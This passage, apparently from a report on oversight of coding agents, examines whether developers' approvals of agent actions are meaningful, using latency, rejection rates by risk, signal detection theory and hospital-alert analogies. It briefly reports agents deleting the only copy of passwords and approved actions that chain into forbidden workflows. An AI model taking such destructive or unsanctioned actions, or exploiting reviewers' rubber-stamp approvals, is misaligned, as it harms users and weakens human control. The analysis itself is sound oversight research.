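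Walton noted that judges had declined only five of 13,593 ordinary wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, and Clarke found similarly lopsided results in other proceedings where judges hear only one side. The same approval rate could arise because government lawyers learn what judges will accept and don't file the rest, or because judges are too trusting when nobody argues the other side.

Agent logs can hide a reviewer's influence in the same way. Suppose the developer from the earlier example rejects the forced push, tells the agent to push to a new branch instead, and approves the second request. The log then shows one rejection and one approval, but doesn't mark the second request as a corrected version of the first. An analyst could group such requests and record whether each proposal went ahead unchanged, went ahead with changes, or was dropped. The analyst would also need to count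 edits made before approval. Claude Code, for instance, lets users rewrite a plan in a text editor before they accept it, and a count of rejected plans would not include that change.

Interrupted work shows up even less in the approval rate. If the developer sees where the agent is heading and stops it before it proposes the forced push, there is no approval prompt to count. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code's turns, so interruptions could be a substantial part of how people control the agent.

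Requests that the agent never makes are the hardest to measure. If a developer writes an instruction that forbids forced pushes, the agent might never propose one. The approval rate would then rise because the agent no longer made the riskiest requests, even though the developer's control had improved. To estimate this effect, an organisation would have to compare similar tasks with and without the instruction.

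The court could defend its approval rate because its staff had written an analysis of each application and could trace what had changed. A developer who answers "Yes" leaves no comparable record. If an organisation counted its users' edits, interruptions and standing instructions and found almost none, that would be a much better reason to suspect rubber-stamp approval than a 97% approval rate.

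## Whether fast approval shows that nobody read the request

In the forced-push example, the developer approved the command after 2.3 seconds, so they can have spent at most that long reading the prompt. An approval rate sets no such limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency among the evidence for whether human approval of an agent is effective, along with how often reviewers edit or reject proposals and the quality of a sample of their reviews. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy states.

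How much 2.3 seconds reveals depends on what the developer had to read.

### How long a request takes to read

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. For a request of W words and a reading speed of r words a minute, the reading-time floor is

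floor in seconds = 60 × W / r.

The table applies this to four requests, first at the average speed and then at 1,000 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review in which Rayner and colleagues concluded that nobody can read faster than that without a severe loss of understanding.

| Request | Words | Floor at 238 words a minute | Floor at 1,000 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm install` | 2 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
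| `git push --force origin main` | 5 | 1.3 s | 0.3 s |
| A command with a short explanation | 40 | 10.1 s | 2.4 s |
| A prompt that displays a whole script | 200 | 50.4 s | 12.0 s |

The developer could therefore have read the forced push at an ordinary speed and had a second left to decide and press a key. If the prompt had contained 40 words, even an exceptionally fast reader could not have read it all in 2.3 seconds.

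The floor is probably too low for most commands, because Brysbaert's figures come from prose. A single "word" in a command may be a file path of 60 characters, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that complex one-line commands can be difficult to interpret. Many developers also read in a second language, which is slower. The floor is furthest below the real reading time when a command runs a script. `python3 setup.py` takes half a second to read, but if the script contains 600 words, reading it takes about two and a half minutes.

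The floor can also be too high, because a reviewer may not need to read every word. Someone checking a deletion might look only for the folder name. Brysbaert reports an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning a text for particular words. At that rate, scanning a 40-word request would take 3.7 seconds. Scanning is enough if the reviewer knows what to look for, but the reviewer could easily miss an unexpected danger.

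### Why one cutoff for every prompt fails

An organisation that treats every approval under three seconds as careless would flag a developer who read `npm install` twice in that time, but accept one who approved a 200-word script after four seconds.

A better test is whether a person's latency grows with the length, novelty and risk of the request. An average reader needs about a quarter of a second for each extra word, so a 40-word request should take about 7.6 seconds longer than a 10-word one. Comparing the two latencies removes the time spent on steps common to every answer, such as noticing the prompt and moving a hand to the keyboard. If a developer's median latency is 1.8 seconds for the short requests and 2.0 for the long ones, they are almost certainly not reading the extra 30 words.

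A developer whose approval latency doesn't vary with request length but rises sharply for an unfamiliar program or a deletion may be saving attention for the requests that need it. If latency doesn't vary with length, novelty or risk, reflexive approval is much more likely.

This test needs the command text, the waiting time and a risk grade, none of which Claude Code exports by default. The comparison works best within one person's record, because people differ in reading speed, screen layout and habits.

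### How testing researchers separate rapid from effortful answers

Researchers who study exams have a similar problem. Students who don't care about a test often answer a question before they could have read it. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response time effort. The researcher sets a time threshold for each question and counts an answer as effortful if it took at least that long. A student's score is the share of questions answered with effort:

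response time effort = effortful answers / all questions.

A student who reached the threshold on 45 of 60 questions would score 0.75. Since each question has its own threshold, a long question can require more time than a short one.

Researchers can also estimate the boundary from the answer times themselves, using a mixture model. The model assumes that the times come from two overlapping groups, one rapid and one effortful, each with a log-normal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, which suits response times because they can't be negative and a few are very long. If π is the share of rapid answers, the distribution of all the times is

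f(t) = π × f_rapid(t) + (1 − π) × f_effortful(t),

and the probability that an answer at time t belongs to the rapid group is π × f_rapid(t) / f(t).

For example, suppose the model estimates that 70% of a developer's approvals belong to a group centred on one second and the rest to a group centred on eight seconds, with a spread of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale for both. An approval after 3.3 seconds would be equally likely to belong to either group. The forced push, approved after 2.3 seconds, would have an 89% chance of belonging to the rapid group. Because the model uses only the approval times and not the reasons some are short, the 89% is not the probability that the developer was careless.

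Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) used such a mixture in *From Delegation to Action Approval* to screen responses to a survey of developers who use coding agents. They designed the survey to take 20 to 30 minutes. Among 379 responses gathered mainly through social media, the completion times appeared to form two groups, and a two-group model fitted much better than a single distribution. The two models differed by 121 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra complexity, and researchers usually treat a difference above 10 as very strong evidence. A response of 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, so the team excluded those under 13 minutes.

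The time limit removed 251 of the 379 responses, all of which had already passed the survey's attention checks. Either the checks let many careless responses through, or the limit removed some people who were honest but quick. Wu and colleagues could accept losing honest responses because they only wanted a clean sample. An organisation that uses the same method to judge its employees would need stronger evidence that the fast group is careless.

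A mixture model would also need several changes to work on approval prompts. A careful reader who sees both two-word and 40-word requests will produce a cluster of short times and a cluster of long ones, and the model could mislabel the short ones as rapid. The analyst would have to fit the model to requests of similar length and type, or first subtract the expected reading time. Pooling a fast reader with a slow one can create the same two clusters, so each person needs a separate baseline, which probably takes hundreds of prompts per person. The model would also need a third group for times when the user was away.

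Even then, the analyst would need a way to check the labels. Exam researchers can use an answer key to test whether rapid answers are right only about as often as guesses would be, but ordinary approval prompts have no answer key. The analyst could instead plant requests known to be dangerous and compare how often they were rejected in rapid and slow responses.

According to Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, response time effort is intended for questions with fixed options that a person must answer before moving on. An approval prompt is like that when a developer is waiting for one agent, but much less so when the developer can leave the prompt open and turn to another agent.

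### Timings from browser warnings and hospital alerts

The largest set of timings for a comparable decision comes from web browsers. In spring 2013, Google Chrome recorded 16.7 million warnings about problems with the security certificate that is supposed to confirm a website's identity. Users clicked through 70.2% of them. Of the users who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds.

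Users were also fastest with the warning they saw most often. Certificates from an untrusted issuer accounted for 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common. Users clicked through 57% of them, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds.

Either warning fatigue or experience could produce this pattern. Many of these warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, and someone who visits the same misconfigured site every morning has good reason to click through quickly. The timings also pool all users, so the quick clicks may have come from different people rather than from the same people paying less attention.

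Hospitals measure "alert dwell time", how long a pop-up alert stays open before a clinician closes it. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million alerts shown to 3,796 clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of the alerts about inpatients in under three seconds. The researchers suspected that many closures under two seconds were habitual, but could not rule out that clinicians had recognised and understood the alerts in that time.

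Clinicians spent longer on alerts about patient safety, a median of 5.2 seconds compared with 2.6 for other alerts. That suggests they were noticing risk, but Elias and colleagues offer other explanations. Safety alerts made up about 4% of the total and were spread over 59 of the 75 alert types, so each was unfamiliar and perhaps harder to understand. They were also more likely to require a typed reply or a changed order. Inpatient alerts that clinicians could accept with one click took a median of 2.2 seconds, while those that needed a typed or menu response took 7.1.

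The same confusion could affect agent logs. Dangerous commands are usually rare, so a developer may slow down because a command is unfamiliar rather than dangerous. An analyst could partly separate the two effects by comparing approval times for rare dangerous commands and rare harmless ones, using only prompts that offer the same choices.

Clinicians responded faster to the same alert once it was familiar. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, its median dwell time was ten seconds for the first two months, then fell to six and stayed there. McDaniel's earlier study of more than 100,000 alerts at a US children's hospital found a median of seven seconds for frequent alerts and 11 for those that appeared only once. The clinicians may have stopped reading, or they may have needed less time to read a familiar alert.

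In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether the faster responses were worse. They asked 127 university students to order 60 medicines on a hospital prescribing system, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. All the students then placed the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts.

| Alerts in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses in the second phase |
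|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen many alerts responded about a third faster, but they were not significantly less accurate. Dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct.

This is good evidence against treating speed as carelessness, but the students had little clinical knowledge, the researchers had told them to work as quickly as possible, and no patient could suffer from a mistake. Overall accuracy is also an incomplete measure for approval prompts, because the odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the right answer was to override the alert and continue than when it was to cancel the order. Baysari and colleagues think the students learned that overriding was the quickest way to finish, since they received no feedback when it was wrong.

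### Programmers who missed defects after nearly six minutes

Dissanayake and colleagues examined how time related to success when programmers used coding agents. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with an agent that edited the code directly. In two of the tasks, the agent introduced a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

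In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent 62% of the time not typing on successful tasks and 43% on unsuccessful ones. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two, and gaze and heart measurements did not do so reliably.

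Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. This supports comparing a developer's latency with their own usual latency rather than with a company average.

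The time difference probably exaggerates the benefit of spending longer on checking. A participant who noticed the missing refunds still had to correct the code and run it again, so catching the defect accounted for some of the extra five minutes. Participants may also have spent some of the pauses without typing waiting for the agent's correction. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants resolving 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another.

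The failures are more informative about long latencies. Almost six minutes was plenty of time to look at a short function, but it did not help participants who were looking for the wrong thing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its solution. In five others, the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Skill also mattered, as self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%.

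Attention also seemed to rise briefly after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this result is tentative. An organisation could look for the same pattern by checking whether latency rises after an accident and how soon it returns to normal.

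These tasks lasted minutes and ended with finished code, whereas an approval prompt usually concerns one action, and people may treat the two differently. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Fast approvals from these developers would correctly suggest that they weren't studying the prompts, but would be a poor guide to how carefully they reviewed the code.

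### Fast answers from informed people, slow answers from absent ones

A developer who asked for the command, or saw it in the agent's plan, already knows the request when the approval prompt appears, so even approval after half a second could be fully informed. An analyst with the session transcript can check whether the command appeared before the approval prompt.

Fast approval is harder to interpret when the command is familiar. A developer who has approved `git push origin main` 200 times can recognise it at a glance, but may also mistake `git push --force origin main` for it. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study described clicking through familiar prompts, and some skipped review altogether when short of time. Comparing approval latency for the usual command with latency for a slightly altered, more dangerous version would help show whether a developer is recognising commands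 or ignoring them.

A well-designed display can also help reviewers decide faster. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes one that led to quicker decisions and somewhat fewer unsafe approvals than a chronological log did.

Latency can also be long when nobody is reading. If a developer approves 99 requests after one second each and leaves the hundredth open for half an hour over lunch, the average latency is 19 seconds. The median is still one second, which makes it the safer summary. To account for absences, Elias and colleagues excluded any alert that stayed open for more than ten minutes, but a four-minute absence would remain in the data.

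Running several agents at once creates a queue of approval requests, so the logged latency can include time spent waiting. Suppose four agents ask for approval at the same moment and the developer spends two seconds on each request. The log will show latencies of two, four, six and eight seconds, an average of five. An analyst can correct for this by measuring from when the prompt appeared or when the same person last answered another prompt, whichever is later. This requires timestamps from all of the person's sessions. It also assumes that the person deals with one request at a time, which may be wrong if several are visible on the screen. It is safer to treat the four requests as a batch and report that the developer had eight seconds for all of them.

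A rise in latency over several months is just as ambiguous. Developers who add allow-rules for routine commands will see only the longer and stranger requests, so their median latency may rise even if they are no more careful. Pull requests can also wait longer while reviewers comment on them less. If an organisation starts to penalise fast approvals, people may wait a few seconds before they click.

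### What very short and very long latencies rule out

People need roughly 0.2 seconds to react to something that appears on a screen. A faster approval can't be a response to the prompt, so it probably came from a key the person was already pressing or a script that answers automatically.

A latency below the 1,000-word-a-minute floor shows that the person did not read the whole request after it appeared. They may have seen the text earlier or needed only part of it. For a very short command, the floor is so low that almost any human response takes longer, so latency alone can hardly ever show that a developer failed to read `npm install`.

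Batches of fast approvals are harder to excuse. Approving ten different 40-word requests in 15 seconds would require reading at 1,600 words a minute, and a developer is unlikely to have known all ten in advance. Doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied, which is enough time to read only about 20 words even at 1,000 words a minute.

A very long latency shows that the person had time to read the request, but not that they read it. A latency of 45 minutes may come from a developer who returned from lunch and clicked "Yes" without looking, or from one who spent that time working out what the command would delete. Analysts can sometimes tell these cases apart if the log also records what the developer did while the prompt was open, such as asking the agent to explain the command.

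## Whether rejections rise with the risk of the action

Latency can show that a developer had no time to read a request, but not whether they would have stopped a dangerous one. Comparing rejection rates across risk levels gives better evidence of that.

### Two companies that both approve 97%

Suppose a bank and a retailer each log 10,000 answered approval prompts and approve 97% of them. A grader who can't see the answers marks 100 requests in each log as high-risk, such as deleting a database or sending customer data outside the company. The other 9,900 are routine.

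| | Bank | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requests rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Routine requests rejected | 240 of 9,900 (2.4%) | 297 of 9,900 (3%) |
| All requests rejected | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |

The bank's users are about 25 times as likely to reject a high-risk request as a routine one. The retailer's users reject 3% of both kinds, as they would if they rejected requests at random.

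This comparison needs far less data than the approval rate does. Ten high-risk requests, or about 1,000 prompts in total, would usually be enough to tell these companies apart. There is a 99.8% chance that the bank's users would reject at least two of the ten, compared with 3.5% for the retailer's users.

However, a high-risk action may be what the user wants. A developer may have told the agent to delete the database, so the bank's 40 approvals could all be correct. The retailer's users may also have rejected the only three high-risk requests that were mistakes. A flat rejection rate is a strong reason to examine the approved high-risk requests, but it doesn't prove that users missed any mistakes.

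### Separating sensitivity from response bias

People may reject more high-risk requests because they have become better at recognising danger, or because they now reject more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart, separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

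Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. Impressions of routine requests follow one bell curve, and impressions of high-risk requests follow another with the same spread but a higher centre. The reviewer rejects any request whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

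Let H be the share of high-risk requests that the reviewer rejects and F the share of routine ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96. The standard formulas, which can be found in Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

If the risk grades match the real danger, H is the catch rate and F is the false rejection rate. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer does not distinguish the two kinds of request at all. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approval. (The sign depends on the convention. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, a negative c means a tendency to accept it.)

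For the bank, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.0242) is −1.97, so d′ is 2.23 and c is 0.86. For the retailer, both z values are −1.88, so d′ is zero and c is 1.88. The two can have the same approval rate because it depends on both d′ and c. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, which often reports accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. Readers can't tell from either figure whether a new interface has changed how much evidence people need before they act.

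Leaning towards approval isn't a fault in itself, because most requests are harmless. If a share p of requests is dangerous, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

best c = (1 / d′) × ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed danger) ].

Suppose all 100 of the bank's high-risk requests were dangerous. Its users' threshold would then be ideal if approving a dangerous request did about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. If the first mistake wasted 40 hours and the second wasted five minutes, the ratio would be 480, and its users would be approving far too readily.

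The formulas fail when a reviewer rejects all or none of the requests in a group, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a rejection to each count and one request to each total. A reviewer who rejected none of 100 high-risk requests would get an H of 0.5 / 101, or about 0.5%.

### An experiment with four approval displays

For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four displays:

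- The **conventional prompt** gave a short description of the action.
- The **exact action** display added details such as the file and the recipient.
- The **chronological log** added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done.
- The **consequence display** contained the same facts as the log, but connected them in a statement of what the action would do. For example, it might state that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether that broke the user's restriction.

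The last two columns below apply the formulas to the pooled answers for each display.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

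People who saw fuller displays were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, but they also rejected more requests of every kind. Approval of unsafe requests fell from 55% in the conventional group to 24% in the consequence group, mostly because of this greater readiness to reject. A reviewer with the conventional group's sensitivity and the consequence group's readiness to reject would approve 33% of unsafe requests, which accounts for about two-thirds of the fall. That reviewer would also approve only 79% of harmless requests. The consequence group's higher sensitivity let it reject more unsafe requests than that reviewer would while approving 86% of harmless ones.

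It is uncertain whether the consequence display worked better than the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. There is stronger evidence that providing more information helped than that rearranging it did.

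The pooled figures also don't show differences between people. Each participant saw only six unsafe requests, too few to estimate an individual d′ reliably. Pooling data from people with different thresholds also usually makes sensitivity look lower than it is.

The participants expected unsafe requests far more often than a working developer would. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people kept the same rejection rates, they would refuse about 185 harmless requests for each unsafe one they caught, with either the conventional prompt or the consequence display. Real users would probably raise their threshold for rejecting a request. If they rejected only 3% of harmless requests and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would catch 27% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 46% with the consequence display. At the median times in the experiment, a developer with 100 prompts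 a day would spend 55 minutes on them with the consequence display, instead of 27 with the conventional prompt.

### Grading risk without seeing the answer

Outside an experiment, graders have to decide which requests were high-risk. If they know that a user rejected a request, they may look harder for something wrong with it, which would make rejections appear to rise with risk even if users had chosen at random. The organisation should therefore hide the user's answer, the latency and everything that happened afterwards from the graders.

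Graders need written criteria set in advance by the organisation. Useful criteria are whether anyone can undo the action, whether it affects people or systems outside the user's own project, and whether the user had authorised it. To apply them, graders need the command, its target and the user's instructions, which logs often omit. Anthropic has graded production sessions by severity, but an organisation needs a grade for each request to assess its reviewers.

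At least two people should grade each request separately, so that the organisation can measure how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when high-risk requests are rare. Two graders who each labelled a random 1% of requests as high-risk would agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

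The two random graders would have a kappa of zero. Disagreement is a problem even in medicine, where people have rated the severity of drug interactions for decades. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared the severity ratings in three databases and recommended a common framework.

Grading all 10,000 requests may be impractical, but grading only the rejections would not show what users let through. A random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain about four high-risk requests at the bank and ten at the retailer, so few that chance could obscure the difference between them. A more efficient method would be to use a crude filter for deletions, privileged commands and outgoing data to find likely high-risk requests, and grade all of those. Grading a random sample of the rest would show how much the filter misses.

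Even careful grading fails if graders see each action in isolation. In the earlier example of an agent that copies a customer list into a report and later publishes the report, a grader who saw only the request to publish would call it routine. A vigilant user who rejected the request would seem to have done so needlessly, and their measured d′ would fall.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also presents software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In tests, it detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected only 16 without its memory of earlier steps, and 30 when it had that memory but could not compare actions with the user's own restrictions. A general list of dangerous commands is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the user wanted. Graders should see each request together with the user's instructions and the steps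 that led to it, and the organisation should also grade whole sessions to find harm that built up over several approvals.

Even with both the chronological log and the consequence display, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

### What drug-safety alerts show about severity

Hospitals have studied this signal for much longer than software companies have. Overriding a drug alert lets the order go ahead, so it corresponds to approving an agent's action, and cancelling or changing the order corresponds to rejecting it.

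*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The difference was statistically significant because the sample was large, but it corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.12.

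The severity label described the recorded allergy rather than the danger to the patient, so what looks like rubber-stamping here may not be. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the same drug before, often after the hospital had recorded the allergy. The drug exactly matched the recorded allergen in only 9.7% of the alerts.

Yet the prescribers' decisions also barely depended on whether the patient had received the drug before. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received it and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of it. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them. Habit seems likely to explain part of the pattern, although many overrides were probably harmless.

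Drug interaction alerts can also be labelled severe when the case isn't dangerous. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases.

Other researchers judged individual overrides against the patient's records. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and the researchers judged about 60% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. They considered 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of alerts that recommended a different medicine because of the patient's kidney function. In a similar study of outpatients, 53% of overrides were judged appropriate,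 ranging from 12% for kidney-related alerts to 92% for allergy alerts.

Prescribers with a high override rate may still be prescribing well. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides from the 62 primary-care providers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and found that 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate.

These judgements appear to track harm. In six intensive care units, pharmacists graded overrides against criteria set in advance, and other reviewers looked for harm without knowing the grades. Inappropriate overrides were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with possible or definite harm. An organisation could review agent approvals the same way, and would learn more than by comparing rejection rates across broad types of command.

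Software can also make rejections rise steeply with risk when the reviewer's judgement is no better. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked orders that triggered the most severe ones, so its doctors' compliance with those alerts was necessarily 100%.

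The other hospital did not vary its alerts by severity. Its doctors complied with 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderately severe ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.87. This modest difference is better evidence of judgement than the 100% compliance. The hospital with the tiered display had 29% compliance with moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% here, so the display may have helped, although the hospitals could have differed in other ways.

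The rise was even steeper at a hospital in Shanghai. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* that the hospital's system stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 96.91% of those that triggered a mandatory review. Doctors could ignore a reminder, had to revise the prescription or give a reason after a warning, and had to revise a prescription under mandatory review before they could issue it.

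Agent logs can contain the same artefact. If an organisation blocks forced pushes with a deny-rule, the log will show rejections of a high-risk action that no user assessed. An analyst should exclude these rejections.

### What developers approve without a close look

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools, so developers seem to take somewhat more care with secrets. Overall, 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type of action.

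Careful code review was a poor predictor of whether developers approved agent actions without close review. Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were, however, less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secrets without close review.

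Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven action types, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, also reported more approval without close review than other developers.

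These developers may have had other safeguards or been watching the agent's output instead. The survey measured self-reported attention and did not record whether people approved anything dangerous. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that its better-informed staff, or those with the most at stake, examine approval prompts more closely.

### Rejections that correct the agent

The main objection to using this signal is that people often reject a request because the agent has misunderstood the task. A developer who stops an agent from rewriting the wrong file is doing useful review, even if the rewrite would have been harmless and easy to reverse. Most of these rejections are of routine requests, so they make the rejection rate appear to rise less with risk.

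The survey suggests that rejections unrelated to risk are common. When asked why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% of developers chose misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% chose changing more than they had requested. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. These are percentages of developers, not of interventions, and the last figure may be low because risky commands are rare. Still, the results make it plausible that most rejections in an ordinary log have little to do with danger.

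A misunderstood request can also lead to a dangerous action. The agents that Qu and colleagues tested deleted the only copy of some passwords because they misjudged what the user meant by tidying a folder. A developer might reject that deletion as "not what I asked for", so the grader should judge the action's likely consequences, not the user's reason for rejecting it.

An organisation can partly answer the objection by sorting rejections by reason. Neither Claude Code nor Codex documents a field for the user's reason, but an organisation that collects the text of users' instructions can often find it in the next one. Suppose 200 of the bank's 240 routine rejections corrected a misunderstanding. Excluding them lowers the rejection rate for routine requests to 0.4% and raises d′ from 2.23 to 2.90.

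If all 297 of the retailer's routine rejections were corrections of this kind, its users were reading many of their prompts, and it would be unfair to call their approvals a rubber stamp. They would still have approved 97 of 100 high-risk requests, and someone would need to check whether the users had wanted those actions.

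## Whether growing auto-approve reflects fatigue or earned trust

An analyst can measure approval rate, latency and rejections only for prompts that people answer, and experienced users answer fewer of them. These users may auto-approve more because they have learned that the agent is reliable, because they want the prompts to stop, or both.

### How auto-approve grows with experience

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how often Claude Code users turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it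 finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched from checking each action to stepping in when something went wrong. This is plausible, but the study averaged over everyone at each level of experience, so it doesn't show that individuals changed. The study was published on 18 February 2026 and covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. If these heavy users preferred auto-approve from the start, the average auto-approve rate would rise with experience even if nobody's habits had changed.

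Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users who always wanted fewer prompts and took a while to change the setting. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the success ratings, which came from Claude, are accurate, this is the pattern to expect from earned trust, and a drop in interventions is not necessarily a sign of fatigue.

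Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) indirectly supports the same view. In about 400,000 sessions, each instruction from an expert led to around 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble, reaching a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. However, Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the agent, and the rating describes knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code.

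The February study estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, but this doesn't show that auto-approve is safe in Claude Code. The estimate describes other organisations' agents, and Anthropic could not link their actions into sessions or tell which were only tests. In the same data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. Involvement may be lower on complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

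### Whether interruptions replace rejections

Users in Manual mode can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt. Under full auto-approve, they have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions should rise even if users pay no more attention.

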